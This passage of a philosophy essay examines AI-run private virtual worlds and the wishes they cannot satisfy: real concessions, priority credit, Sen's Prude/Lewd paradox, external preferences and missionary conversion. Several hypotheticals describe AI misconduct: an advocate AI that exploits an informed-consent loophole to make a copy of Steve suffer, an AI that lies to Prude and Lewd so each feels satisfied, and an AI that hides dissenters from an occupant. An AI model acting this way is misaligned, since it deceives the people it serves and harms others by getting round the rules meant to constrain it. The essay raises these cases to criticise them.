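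The geologist could run a simulated flood through a simulated valley. If the AI based the simulation on honest measurements of the real valley, the result would be evidence, as computer model results are now. If the AI adjusted the simulation until the flood fitted, she would learn nothing. Some facts about the physical world also matter to occupants whether or not they take an interest in them. For example, being certain that the computers' cooling system cannot fail does not make a person any safer.

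Morality is more controversial. Suppose an occupant keeps conscious servants who are not allowed to leave, and wants to be right that this is permissible. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On that view, the occupant might still be wrong even if the AI filled the world with priests and philosophers who all approved.

Anti-realists have several answers. A relativist who thinks right and wrong depend on a society's attitudes would have to say the approving priests could make the occupant right. Many people would see this as a reason to reject relativism. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that all claims about objective right and wrong are false. If he is right, nobody can satisfy the wish to be morally right, inside a private world or outside it. Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn think that moral judgments express attitudes, but deny that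 attitudes make things right. When they say slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, they are expressing opposition to slavery even then. They could therefore condemn the occupant's household as firmly as a realist.

### Waiting for the critics to concede

In the 1920s the geologist J Harlen Bretz argued that a gigantic flood had carved the dry channels of eastern Washington State. Leading geologists attacked the idea at a meeting in 1927, and decades passed before most of the profession accepted it. Bretz received American geology's highest medal in 1979, when he was in his nineties. He is said to have complained that all his enemies were dead, so he had nobody to gloat over.

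By then the theory had been accepted, and Bretz had been confident of it for half a century. But he never got to hear certain people admit he was right. A private world could restage the 1927 meeting with a better ending, but the critics in it would concede because the AI had written their lines. A concession is worth having when it comes from someone who really held the opposite view and gave it up because of the evidence.

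In the answer where he discusses simulated paradises, Aaronson also says he loves it when outcasts such as the mathematician Alan Turing make everyone else pay attention by being "inconveniently right". This is hard to do in a private paradise because nobody else is there to pay attention.

### Merton on being first

Discoverers often want credit for having been first as well as agreement. In "Priorities in Scientific Discovery" (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton asks why scientists have fought so often over this credit. Newton quarrelled with Robert Hooke and then with Leibniz, and there was a long controversy over whether Cavendish, Watt or Lavoisier had first shown that water is a compound.

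Merton traced these disputes over credit for discoveries to the rules of science itself. Scientists expect one another to contribute something new and to give it away for anyone to use, so the only property a discoverer can keep is recognition for having made the discovery. Merton did not think vanity was a sufficient explanation, because some of the scientists involved were unusually modest, and friends or compatriots with nothing to gain often argued their case.

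A million people can each know the whole of a theorem, but if ten people prove it independently, only one can be first, barring a tie. In Pagano's terms, the theorem is a public good and priority is a positional good.

Newton tried to win recognition as the first inventor of calculus by controlling the judges. When Leibniz complained to the Royal Society, of which Newton was president, a committee of Newton's supporters found in Newton's favor. Newton secretly drafted much of its report and later reviewed it anonymously. Historians now think that the two men invented calculus independently, and that Newton did so earlier but Leibniz published first. Newton was right, and certain, that he had come first, but the report did not make Leibniz or his allies on the Continent concede.

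An occupant could invent calculus in a private world where nobody had heard of it. This would be a great achievement, but she would be first only among people whose maker had kept calculus from them. Such rediscoveries might be common. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton's 1961 claim that all scientific discoveries are in principle "multiples", which more than one person makes or would have made. If so, people in separate worlds who exchanged no news would keep repeating one another's discoveries, and each could believe they were first. Merton thought repetition helped science by making a discovery more likely to be taken up quickly, but that benefit would disappear if nobody heard about the repetitions.

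### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

People can still argue over who deserves credit for a proof after it has been shown to be correct, as they did in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and a million-dollar prize problem in mathematics asks whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. According to Quanta Magazine, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced late on 7 September that he and Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, had proved a breakdown for related equations that ignore viscosity. They had used AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Twelve hours later, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of its AI agents had proved a breakdown for Navier–Stokes itself. The proof-checking software Lean had confirmed the proof, so the argument was mainly about credit.

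In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company says it began after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about the pair. It recognises their priority on the problem they had solved and denies that its researchers or agents saw their unpublished work. But it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and said he did not know whether OpenAI had used them. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports his further allegation that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI pushed to leave Alpöge out as an author because he worked for a competitor. Bubeck called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*

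Other people had a claim to credit too. Both teams relied on ideas from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and the European Mathematical Society (2026) named Fan Zheng among those whose strategy OpenAI's solution closely followed. Money seems to have mattered little, since OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a paper on Navier–Stokes itself. OpenAI's proof allows an outside force to act on the fluid. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that Buckmaster and Alpöge argue that a breakdown can occur without one, the version that many mathematicians regard as the real problem.

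Live Science reports that the mathematician Terence Tao worried people would stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour could set off a huge AI effort to reach the result first. Private worlds would keep work completely secret from other mathematicians, but the AI running them would see every draft. An occupant who wanted credit outside their world would need a trustworthy record of what the AI had contributed and whom else it had told.

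### When disagreement is evidence

Critics are useful to the geologist even if they never concede, because their disagreement may be a sign that she is wrong. Like praise, disagreement is a weaker sign the more likely it was to come whether she was right or wrong.

Suppose she is 80% confident, and a colleague who has studied the valley would reject a false theory 80% of the time and a true one 20% of the time. If he rejects hers, her confidence should fall to

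(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 50%

If a second, equally good colleague independently rejects her theory, her confidence in it should fall from 50% to 20%. If the second colleague is only repeating the first, her confidence should stay at 50%. Rejection by a critic who would reject any theory of hers should not change it.

Philosophers disagree about how far to give way to someone who seems equally reliable. In an example by David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident. Thomas Kelly replies that the reasoning matters as well as the disagreement, so the friend who calculated correctly may be entitled to more confidence than the one who made a mistake.

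The friends can at least compare how often each has been right before. On a subject such as abortion there is no agreed record, and Adam Elga points out that each side may count the other's answers on related questions as signs of bad judgment. This makes dissent harder to use as evidence, though a dissenter with a good argument can still show someone a mistake.

Kelly also imagined a tyrant who kills everybody on one side of a philosophical dispute. The survivors all agree, but the victims' arguments are as good as they were before. A private world could produce the same agreement without hurting anyone, by hiding dissenters from its occupant.

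The harm from hiding rejections shows up over many cases. Suppose 100 geologists are each 80% confident of a different theory, and 80 of the theories are true. Their colleagues, who are as reliable as the one above, would reject 16 of the true theories and 16 of the false ones. If an AI hides these 32 rejections, the 32 geologists stay at least 80% confident, although only half of them are right. It is worse if they think their colleagues have read the work and found nothing to criticise, because they should then become 94% confident. Without any hiding, 64 of the 68 theories that escaped rejection would be true.

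An honest AI could do better than the colleagues by giving the geologist the strongest case against her theory, or by telling her whether the evidence supported it. If it said she was right, she would have good reason to feel certain. But by then her fiercest critic might also have a private world, and might have asked never to hear about the valley again. The AI could not grant that request and also get him to admit to her that she was right.

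## Preferences about how other people live

The geologist wants to hear from her critic, who wants to be left alone, but they at least know each other. Many people also have preferences about how strangers live, including what they read, whom they sleep with, and whether they pray, even when those strangers have done nothing to them. A private world would let someone avoid people whose way of life he disliked, but they would go on living that way elsewhere.

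### Whose wishes should count

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin called such wishes external preferences. They are about what other people receive or how they live, whereas personal preferences are about what one enjoys oneself. In one of his examples, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 40 people would use the pool, 45 would use the theatre, and 15 would use neither but think theatres immoral. The theatre wins by 45 to 40 if the town counts only personal preferences, but the pool wins by 55 to 45 if it counts external preferences too.

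Dworkin thought the town should ignore the preferences of the 15. Otherwise the theatregoers lose because of what other people think of their way of life, which he considered incompatible with treating them as equals. He also argued that counting external preferences gives some people's wishes double weight, since the swimmers' wishes get extra support from people who will never swim. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that each of the 15 still has only one vote. Hart seems right about the counting, but Dworkin's argument about equality doesn't depend on double counting.

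Dworkin's filter also removes kind wishes, such as a father's wish that his daughter should have a theatre to go to. The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower filter in the same year. As a utilitarian, he wanted society to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, but he excluded preferences that came from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that we have a reason to help other people get what they want because we wish them well, and that this goodwill cannot be a reason to help one person hurt another. In later work he adopted Dworkin's distinction and excluded all external preferences.

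With private worlds, the swimmers could have a pool and the theatregoers a theatre, and only the 15 would be dissatisfied. The result is the same as if the AI had applied Dworkin's filter. If Dworkin was right, the 15 have no fair complaint, but they may still be angry and may try to close the theatre.

### Yampolskiy's exception

Yampolskiy allows for such people in a single phrase. He says his scheme is strictly better for everyone "not valuing decreasing quality of value alignment for other agents", meaning everyone except those who want other people's worlds to suit their occupants less well.

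This exception is ambiguous, because it may cover people who aren't malicious. Suppose Ann wants Ben to spend Sunday at worship and would be delighted if he enjoyed it, but Ben, even after long reflection, wants a market. Ann doesn't want to make Ben's world suit him less well, but granting her wish would do so. Separation would give her a church but end any chance of a law closing the market, so she might consider herself worse off.

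The claim that everyone else gains may be false if the exception does not include Ann. But including her means including anyone who disapproves of how someone else wants to live, which could be most people.

### Two readers and one book

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the complaint that majority rule is illiberal. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them, even if most people would prefer your walls white. Sen then proves that even a little of this freedom can conflict with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should too.

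In Sen's example there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, usually called Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it, or Lewd does, or nobody does.

| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude dislikes the book but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy it, but he would like it even better if Prude had to read it. Three steps lead to a cycle:

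1. The choice between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it is Prude's own business. He prefers nobody, so nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it.
2. The choice between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it is Lewd's business. He wants to read it, so Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it.
3. Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd. By the Pareto principle, Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it.

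So it is better for nobody to read the book than for Prude to read it, better for Prude to read it than Lewd, and better for Lewd to read it than nobody. Whichever outcome society picks, another is better under one of the two principles. Sen proved that some set of individual rankings will produce this conflict under any rule that respects unanimous preferences and gives at least two people control over one such choice each. The proof does not need Arrow's condition that society's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

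*Lewd and Prude* (Holbo, 2009) quotes a version by G. A. Cohen in which Lewd hopes the book will teach Prude to like pornography, and Prude thinks the book is less dangerous in his own hands than in Lewd's. A reader's comment points out that the example would also work with a heretical book, or with a ham sandwich that tempts two observant Jews or Muslims.

In Cohen's version, neither man has to wish the other harm, so Harsanyi's original filter, which removes only hostile wishes, might leave the cycle in place. Dworkin's filter would end the cycle by removing their external preferences. Prude would then want not to read the book and Lewd would want to read it, and both are satisfied if only Lewd reads it.

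### The same book in two private worlds

If each man has a private world, each can have his own copy of the book, so it is also possible for both to read it. Suppose Prude thinks this would be the worst outcome and Lewd thinks it would be the best.

| Outcome | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reads it | 1st choice | 4th choice |
| Only Prude reads it | 2nd choice | 2nd choice |
| Only Lewd reads it | 3rd choice | 3rd choice |
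| Both read it | 4th choice | 1st choice |

Prude prefers not to read the book whatever Lewd does, and Lewd prefers to read it whatever Prude does. If each decides for himself, only Lewd reads it, and both men get their third choice. They would both prefer that only Prude read it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Private worlds would therefore protect Prude's and Lewd's right to choose their own reading, but would leave them with an outcome that both would trade for another. Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend less on rules for social choice than on people learning to respect each other's choices. If Prude and Lewd stopped minding what the other read, they would have no reason to trade.

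### Whether Prude and Lewd could make a deal

Holbo thinks the example is no problem for liberals, because the men can agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd will not, and liberalism has always allowed people to make silly agreements. A commenter, dsquared, objects that someone would have to enforce the agreement. If Lewd picked up the book a week later, the state would have to penalise him, and a liberal state should refuse to enforce some contracts, such as one that pays drug addicts to be sterilised. Another commenter replies that two friends can make a deal without involving the state.

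Friends can keep such a deal partly because they see each other. In separate worlds, Prude could leave the book unread and Lewd could read it in secret, and each would know that the other had a reason to cheat. Unless they were unusually honest, the deal would fail.

An AI that ran both worlds could enforce the trade by making sure that Prude read every page and keeping the book out of Lewd's world. But if Lewd changed his mind, the AI would have to refuse him a book in his own world because a man he never saw disapproved of it. So they could trade only if they gave up some of their freedom and trusted the AI to watch them both.

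Prude and Lewd would also have to trust the AI not to lie. An AI designed only to make them feel satisfied could tell Prude that nobody was reading the book and Lewd that both men were. Each man would then think he had his first choice.

### Whether rights are rankings

Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that Sen had misdescribed rights. Lewd's right to choose his reading gives that decision to him instead of society, and does not require society to rank one outcome above another. People exercise their rights first, and society can rank only the outcomes that remain. On this view, the first two steps of Sen's argument are mistaken, so there is no cycle.

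Nozick's reply still works if neither man can see what the other is doing, because Lewd's right to read the book does not depend on who is watching. Private worlds would put Nozick's idea of rights into practice very thoroughly. But his reply only removes the contradiction, and both men still get their third choice.

### Bob, Steve and OldSteve

Prude can do little about Lewd's reading without Lewd's agreement. Cederborg's criticism of ELYSIUM is about someone whose AI could do much more than Prude can. Cederborg assumes that every rule in the plan works exactly as written and that each person's AI, called an advocate, represents that person perfectly.

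In his example, Bob does not want to hurt anybody. But he wants an ethical AI to build his world, and he believes that an ethical AI must punish any heretics who exist. He would prefer that there were none. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's advocate looks for a way to punish him.

The rules ban torture, so the advocate uses the loophole that Cederborg found in informed consent. The advocate creates OldSteve, the person Steve would have become in certain circumstances, who consents because he believes he has a duty to exist. OldSteve then suffers terribly because of the way his own mind works. Steve would be horrified, because he thinks of OldSteve as a version of himself. The advocate can also make many slightly different copies of OldSteve and keep them alive for a long time.

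Like Prude, Bob would probably pass Harsanyi's test for malice, because he acts from duty and regrets the suffering. Yampolskiy's exception might not cover him either, since he values an ethical AI and would have been happier if Steve had agreed with him.

Roko first answered that this would be a problem only if the advocates were far more powerful than the AIs that check for aggression. Cederborg replied that power was irrelevant, because he had already assumed perfect enforcement and Bob's advocate had not broken any rule. A new rule could ban OldSteve, but the advocate would look for another gap, and it would be cleverer than the people who wrote the rules. Cederborg compared this to keeping an AI in a box it wants to leave. Fixing every weakness humans can find is not enough if the AI can find others, so he thought it was safer not to build an AI that wants to get out.

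### Hiding worlds from each other

Roko's main protection for Steve is the cosmic block, which would hide him from other worlds. Outsiders could still run a few specified tests on a hidden world, for example to check for torture.

Cederborg replies that blocking information about what happens inside each world could make things worse for Steve. The test for torture would not detect what was happening to OldSteve. Steve would never hear about it, so he could not use Roko's scheme for paying to cancel computations in another world.

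Even if Steve never learned of OldSteve, and Bob's advocate so failed to horrify him, OldSteve would still suffer, whatever we think about personal identity. Steve also considers OldSteve to be himself in the sense that matters, so by his own standards he would be suffering in Bob's world.

Roko then suggests a stronger block, under which Bob's advocate could not know that Steve existed. Steve would also disappear from Bob's memory, so Bob would have no reason to ask for OldSteve. But Roko admits that Bob might still want to harm people of a certain kind. Bob's advocate could then create OldEve, based on someone with a personality like Steve's.

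Cederborg also objects that Bob would still believe in punishing heretics, so his advocate would keep looking for them. Steve would have left traces, perhaps by changing a friend's character or splitting a group of colleagues. Advocates would also learn about strangers when they discussed who might share a world with whom.

Removing the traces would mean deleting far more than Bob's memories of Steve. For example, two friends who once nearly fell out over Steve would no longer know why they had been cool towards each other for years. The AI would have to work out what each of them really wanted without knowing about some of the most important events in their lives. The advocates could not write the rules for deleting memories, because they would have to represent people whose memories were already gone. Humans or some other AI would have to write those rules.

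Hiding worlds would do more for people who are upset only by what they see than for people who object to how others live. If Prude never heard about Lewd again, he might stop thinking about him. But Prude's wish that Lewd not read the book can go unsatisfied even if Prude never learns that Lewd read it.

### A say over the wishes that concern you

Cederborg thinks the plan goes wrong before anyone writes a rule, because billions of powerful AIs would adopt their users' wishes about Steve, and he would have no influence over which of those wishes they adopted. Cederborg proposes giving each person a say over whether any such AI adopts a preference that refers to them.

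This differs from giving people control over everything they care about. Prude and Lewd both care about what Lewd reads, so they cannot both control it. But Lewd could refuse to let Prude's AI adopt any aim concerning his reading, and Prude could do the same to Lewd's AI, without contradiction. Cederborg says that avoiding AIs that want to hurt people is necessary for a good plan but not sufficient, and he doesn't claim that everyone would then get what they wanted.

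The proposal has an advantage over both Dworkin's filter and Harsanyi's. Steve could let his mother's AI try to make him happy and stop Bob's from trying to punish him, without anyone judging whether Bob's motives were malicious. Roko objects that influence over the preferences of a single entity would cause much more conflict than control over separate places.

Roko's objection has some force. Bob's belief is about heretics in general and does not mention Steve. If every heretic gets a say, so should everyone affected by any other general principle, and a principle about how all people should live would require asking eight billion people. OldSteve could not have had a say before he existed. And if a say amounts to a veto, someone who was cruel to conscious inhabitants could forbid every other AI from wanting the cruelty to stop.

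### How much people care about distant lives

Roko concedes that there is no fully satisfactory answer yet to people who want rights over each other's worlds, but considers this wish weaker than the wish for a place of one's own. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy took a similar view in a 2021 online discussion with the writer Wei Dai. She thought most people cared little about what happened far from them, though they might pretend to care more, so private utopias would be close to the best outcome for each of them. She would rather put up with distant things she disapproved of than let other people control her life.

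Dai was more worried, because status competition makes up a large part of people's lives and Dai was not sure how isolated utopias would work for them. Dai also feared that people who asked an AI to make them more moral might really want fewer doubts about their existing beliefs. If so, Bob might come to care even more about heretics.

Dai quoted Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, which argues that people display moral views to gain status. If so, disapproval of strangers might fade in a private world, where it would impress no independent minds. Storr's examples include a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, only 31 of which were anonymous. But this is weak evidence, because many living donors give a kidney to a relative, who would almost certainly know who the donor was.

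There is also evidence that people care about strangers they will never meet. In the early 1790s the campaigner Thomas Clarkson estimated that about 300,000 people in Britain had given up sugar grown by slaves. The boycott shows that such concern was common, but giving up sugar was too small a sacrifice to show that the concern was strong.

Even weak preferences could greatly affect what an AI does if it has resources to spare. Suppose Bob cares a hundred times as much about his own world as about heretics, but needs only a tenth of his computing capacity to make his world perfect. The best remaining use of the other nine-tenths, for the AI advocate acting on his behalf, is to look for heretics such as Steve.

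Weak preferences can also add up. Kosoy imagined an AI that settled everyone's claims by bargaining. A standard method, due to the mathematician John Nash, chooses the outcome with the largest product when one multiplies together how much each person gains from the agreement. Suppose a million people dislike a celebrity, and punishing her would increase each one's gain by a thousandth of one per cent. The product would grow by a factor of

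1.00001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22,000

so the method would punish her even if this destroyed 99.99% of what she gained from the agreement. Kosoy acknowledged that such people might do badly under Nash's method. She expected a different one, which roughly maximises the smallest gain, to treat them better.

### Bargaining in two stages

Dai asked why a large group that wanted to punish somebody would not get its way. Kosoy replied that the AI should bargain twice. In the first round, it would treat each person as if everyone else's experiences were already just as that person wished. Prude would then care only about not reading the book, and Lewd only about reading it, so only Lewd would read it. The second round would use people's real preferences, but guarantee each person an outcome at least as good as the first round's. Both men would rather have only Prude read the book than only Lewd, so the AI would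 have only Prude read it.

The procedure would therefore give Prude and Lewd the deal they wanted, and it would let the celebrity refuse any punishment that left her worse off than the first round had. Like the deal between the two men, it would depend on an AI that could see into both worlds and enforce the result.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that somebody might want an experience that included another person's suffering in every detail. The first round would still count this wish, because it is formally about the wisher's own experience. Kosoy hoped that a theory still under development would rule such wishes out.

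Dworkin noticed a similar difficulty with his distinction. A white student's wish for white classmates is about who the student studies with, but it may exist only because the student looks down on black people. In a private world, Bob could likewise present a wish to punish heretics as a wish about his own surroundings.

### Spite and concern

Suppose Cara keeps conscious servants in her world and beats them, and Ann wants her to stop. Ann's wish, like Prude's, is about how someone else lives, so Dworkin's filter would remove it. But the servants' wish not to be beaten is a personal preference. If the AI counted that preference, the servants would not need Ann's support.

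The filter is therefore much safer if the AI counts every mind that can suffer. Kosoy's scheme would count only the people alive when the AI started, partly because only their agreement would be needed to launch it. She thought later minds would do well if those people wanted them to. Cara's servants would then be protected only by the preferences of people like Ann, and an AI that discarded all external preferences would remove that protection.

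Someone might want Cara to lose her servants out of spite or out of concern for them. The AI could tell these motives apart by offering to replace the servants with unconscious characters who screamed just as convincingly. This should satisfy Ann if she is concerned for the servants. It would not satisfy someone who wanted Cara to be unhappy, or someone like Prude, who might think that even pretended cruelty was bad for Cara. If Cara accepted the replacements, her quarrel with Ann would be over. If she insisted on real pain, the AI could not satisfy both her and Ann.

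Hiding worlds from each other would protect Cara from people who hated her, but it would also stop Ann from finding out about the servants. Ann need not see inside Cara's world, however, and might be content with a truthful report that nobody in any world was beating anyone. Steve would need more, because that report could be true while OldSteve suffered in Bob's world.

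## Winning converts

Prude would be content if Lewd left the book alone, whatever Lewd thought of it. Ann wants more from Ben. She would like him to share her beliefs and come to her Sunday service because of them, and closing his market would not achieve that.

### What counts as a convert

The Christian duty to convert people comes mainly from the end of Matthew's Gospel, where Jesus tells his followers to make disciples of all nations. Those nations already existed and had beliefs of their own. In Religion Unplugged's *Churchgoers Eager — If Not Intentional — About Sharing Their Faith*, Scott McConnell, director of the polling organisation Lifeway Research, calls the instruction to make disciples Jesus's "last command". Under the Second Vatican Council's 1965 decree on missions, the Catholic Church forbids forcing people to accept the faith or luring them into it by improper means. The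 Qur'an likewise says that there is no compulsion in religion, and tells Muslims to invite people with wisdom.

Ann therefore needs an unbeliever who could have turned her down and who changed his mind for reasons she considers good. A designed convert does not meet these conditions. If an AI creates a congregation of believers, nobody in it has changed their mind. If it creates unbelievers who are certain to convert at the first sermon, the designer has settled the outcome in advance, as with Nora's admirer. And if Ann thinks Ben will miss heaven, creating a thousand new believers leaves him in as much danger as before.

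The AI could instead give Ann conscious inhabitants with open minds, who might well reject her message. Their conversions could be real, at least if her church accepts that such minds have souls. But suppose she orders a thousand and converts six hundred. If she believes that unbelievers are damned, by her own beliefs she has caused four hundred people to exist and be damned, and she should not have ordered any. A missionary with milder views about unbelievers could accept the arrangement more easily.

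Some people share their faith to pass on something they love rather than to rescue anyone. In the preface to Barna's *Reviving Evangelism*, a report by a Christian polling firm, Craig Springer of Alpha USA compares evangelism to telling people about a fantastic restaurant. Conscious newcomers to a private virtual world who had never encountered the faith could satisfy that wish to share fairly well.

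Secular movements can need real converts too. When L. L. Zamenhof published Esperanto, his proposed international language, in 1887, his first book included forms on which readers could promise to learn it if ten million other people publicly promised the same. He received far fewer promises. An AI could fill a private world with ten million fluent speakers overnight, but that would not achieve what Zamenhof wanted. He had grown up among Poles, Russians, Germans and Jews who distrusted one another, and he wanted such people to be able to talk to each other. By contrast, a movement that seeks converts only to stop a practice, such as killing animals for food, may need no more of them once the practice has ended.

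### Nozick's three kinds of utopian

Nozick considers missionaries in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* when he asks who would accept a society made up of voluntary communities. He divides utopians, people with a vision of the best way to live, by what they want for everybody else:

- **Imperialistic** utopians would force everyone into one kind of community.
- **Missionary** utopians want everyone to live in one kind of community, but only if they can persuade them.
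- **Existential** utopians want their kind of community to exist and survive, so that people who like it can join. They do not need everyone to do so.

Nozick expects existential utopians to support his framework wholeheartedly, and imperialists to oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them. He thinks missionaries will support it because they consider voluntary adherence crucial, although they will not especially admire the variety it allows. Missionaries can also expect to win people over, since each thinks good and rational people would all choose the community he or she recommends. Nozick notes one exception, a utopian who thinks people are too corrupt to choose the best way of life and can never be made good enough to do so. Such a person would want to impose it for ever.

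The missionaries need an audience. In Nozick's framework, founders try to persuade others to join them, people try out communities and leave the ones they dislike, and a movement grows as more people see how it works. If private worlds had open borders, much of this could continue. Ann could preach, and Ben might wander into her service out of curiosity.

If Ben can refuse all contact, even the news that Ann's church exists, the framework is a much worse deal for Ann. She accepted his freedom to say no because she expected him to say yes once he understood, but if he refuses contact, he will never hear her case. An existential utopian loses much less. Someone who wants to live in a monastery, for example, needs a few other monks but doesn't have to convert Ben.

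Yampolskiy wants the AI to follow the wishes people would have if they knew more and had thought longer, so it might do Ann's missionary work for her. If she is right that anyone who understood her faith would accept it, the AI should discover this about Ben and find a way to tell him, even if he has asked not to hear from missionaries. A confident missionary might welcome the plan. But the AI might conclude that on reflection Ben would be an atheist, or that Ann would. It would in effect be judging which religion people have most reason to believe, and few missionaries would agree in advance to accept its conclusion.

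### Memetic contamination and the children's lesson

In Scott Alexander's archipelago, each community may limit outside information to prevent "memetic contamination", the spread of unwanted ideas from other communities. Under the rule as reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged, no community may broadcast media that treat women as objects into a community that rejects such media, and nobody may bring televisions to people who have given up modern technology. A community could use the same rule to keep out all missionaries.

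The main exception is the lesson that all children must take. Alexander imagines conservative Christians whose daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She has a right to leave, but she may not know this, or may have learned to see leaving as a betrayal. A representative of the central government therefore teaches every child a basic view of the world and what other communities exist, and explains how to ask for a way out. The list of communities begins with the capital, a neutral place that admits anyone, and ends with a reminder that people who find enough supporters can found their own.

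The lesson is a compromise between the parents' right to be left alone and the child's right to be reached by outsiders. The parents have to admit a teacher they did not choose, but they keep control of nearly everything else the child hears. The missionary gets a place on a list but no chance to preach. Nozick saw the same difficulty and did not resolve it. He thought that children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, but that a community might not want its young people to know about a sexually free community a hundred miles away. He also rejected compulsory information programmes meant to protect people from joining the wrong community.

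In *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star*, the pseudonymous critic EverythingWrongWithSSC asks who would teach the lesson and who would decide its contents. No syllabus could be neutral about everything. If the parents teach that God made the world in six days, a lesson giving a basic view of the world must either contradict them or leave out geology. The lesson also couldn't cover every community properly. A course of 200 hours that gave equal time to 10,000 communities would spend 72 seconds on each, so whoever chose what to emphasise would have great influence. Unlike missionaries, the government's teacher would have a right to enter every community.

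The same critic predicts that most communities would break up into groups of one or two, because anyone who disliked a rule or faced a punishment could start a new island. The archipelago would then be close to a set of private worlds, and the lesson would do little for adults. A man who sealed his world at twenty would know about the alternatives that existed when he was at school, but nobody could tell him at sixty about a faith founded since. He would at least have made that choice himself, whereas a community in the archipelago that shuts out missionaries makes it for all its members, and those who would like to listen can do so only by leaving.

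### Two missionary groups and a hundred people

Missionaries could not all succeed even if every world stayed open, because some faiths are exclusive. Nobody can be an observant Muslim and a Baptist at the same time, so exclusive faiths compete for members. They also compete for people's limited time and attention, as singers do. Other beliefs combine easily. A person can support both Esperanto and vegetarianism, and many Japanese people take part in both Buddhist and Shinto rites.

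Suppose a town has 100 people, of whom 40 belong to faith A, 40 to faith B and 20 to neither. In a year, a faith that sends out missionaries converts a tenth of the other faith's members and half of the unaffiliated. If both send missionaries, they split the unaffiliated converts equally.

| Who sends missionaries | Faith A | Faith B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Only A | 54 | 36 | 10 |
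| Only B | 36 | 54 | 10 |
| Both | 45 | 45 | 10 |

At first both groups can grow. Once they have converted all the unaffiliated people, each has 50 members, and any further gain for one is a loss for the other. If both keep sending missionaries, each wins five people a year from the other and neither grows. If only one stops, it shrinks. Each group wants all hundred people, so at least one of them must be disappointed.

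The missionaries' work may do some good, because the ten people who change faiths each year may find their new one more convincing or more helpful. In this it differs from the training of two swimmers who want only to beat each other, which is wasted. But a missionary for A who thinks that B leads people to hell will not count the five people who left A for B as a benefit.

If everyone refused outside contact, missionaries could no longer reach other groups' members. Each group would therefore have a strong reason to recruit as many people as possible before the worlds closed to outsiders. A group that usually lost members through outside contact might even want the worlds to close early.

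A faith's main competitor is often no religion at all. According to Pew Research Center's *Religion and Spirituality in East Asian Societies*, 23% of South Korean adults grew up without a religion, but 52% now have none. About 35% of adults had left a childhood religion and become unaffiliated, while 6% had moved the other way. A congregation can also grow without gaining new believers. Gryboski (2026), in *Pastors report rising worship attendance, but fewer new commitments to Christ*, describes a study in which most pastors reported higher attendance, but the share of attendees who were new converts or had not previously gone to church had fallen sharply over a decade. Some of the growth may have come from people moving from other churches.

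### How many believers want converts

Pew Research Center's *The World's Muslims* (2013), the broadest survey of Muslims, reports that in most of the countries surveyed, at least half of Muslims considered it a religious duty to try to convert others. The share was 96% in Afghanistan and 88% in Egypt, but only 31% in Indonesia. Views on salvation may explain part of the variation. In Egypt, 96% thought that only Islam leads to heaven, compared with 29% in Kazakhstan, where 77% said they had no duty to convert anyone.

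In Barna's *Faith's Shrinking Influence* (2025), 31% of American Christians strongly agreed that they had a personal responsibility to share their faith, four percentage points lower than in 2000 but slightly higher than in 2024. The figure is much higher when it includes people who agree less strongly. Christian Today's *Number of American Christians who believe evangelism is their responsibility plummets* reports an earlier Barna poll in which 64% agreed that every Christian has this responsibility, down from 89% in 1993. Christian Today's *Only 35% of Evangelicals think they're ready to share biblical truths* reports a 2024 survey in which 92% of evangelicals thought Christians should share biblical truths with people who hold different views.

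People act on this duty less often than they affirm it. In the Lifeway study that Religion Unplugged describes, the average US Protestant churchgoer had told someone the story of their faith twice in six months. About 27% had not done so, and only 8% had more than ten times.

Some believers also have doubts about trying to convert people. Christianity Today reports a Barna survey in which more than 90% of practising Christians agreed that coming to know Jesus was the best thing that could happen to someone. Yet 47% of the millennials among them thought it wrong to share their beliefs in the hope of converting someone of another faith. The Washington Stand's *Survey* (2026) lists common reasons Christians gave in 2022 for not sharing their faith, including that other religions can lead to heaven and that people should not impose their ideas on others. Christians who give the first reason would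 lose little if Ben sealed his world, but those who give only the second may still badly want him to believe.

Many potential listeners would rather not hear from missionaries. Pew Research Center found that 83% of adults in Japan and 77% in South Korea considered it unacceptable to try to persuade others to join one's religion. Even among South Korean Christians, 70% said so. Hong Kong was the only one of the five places surveyed where a majority, 67%, found it acceptable. These figures suggest that many people would use a setting that kept missionaries out, though they might still listen to a friend.

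### Whether a chance to speak is enough

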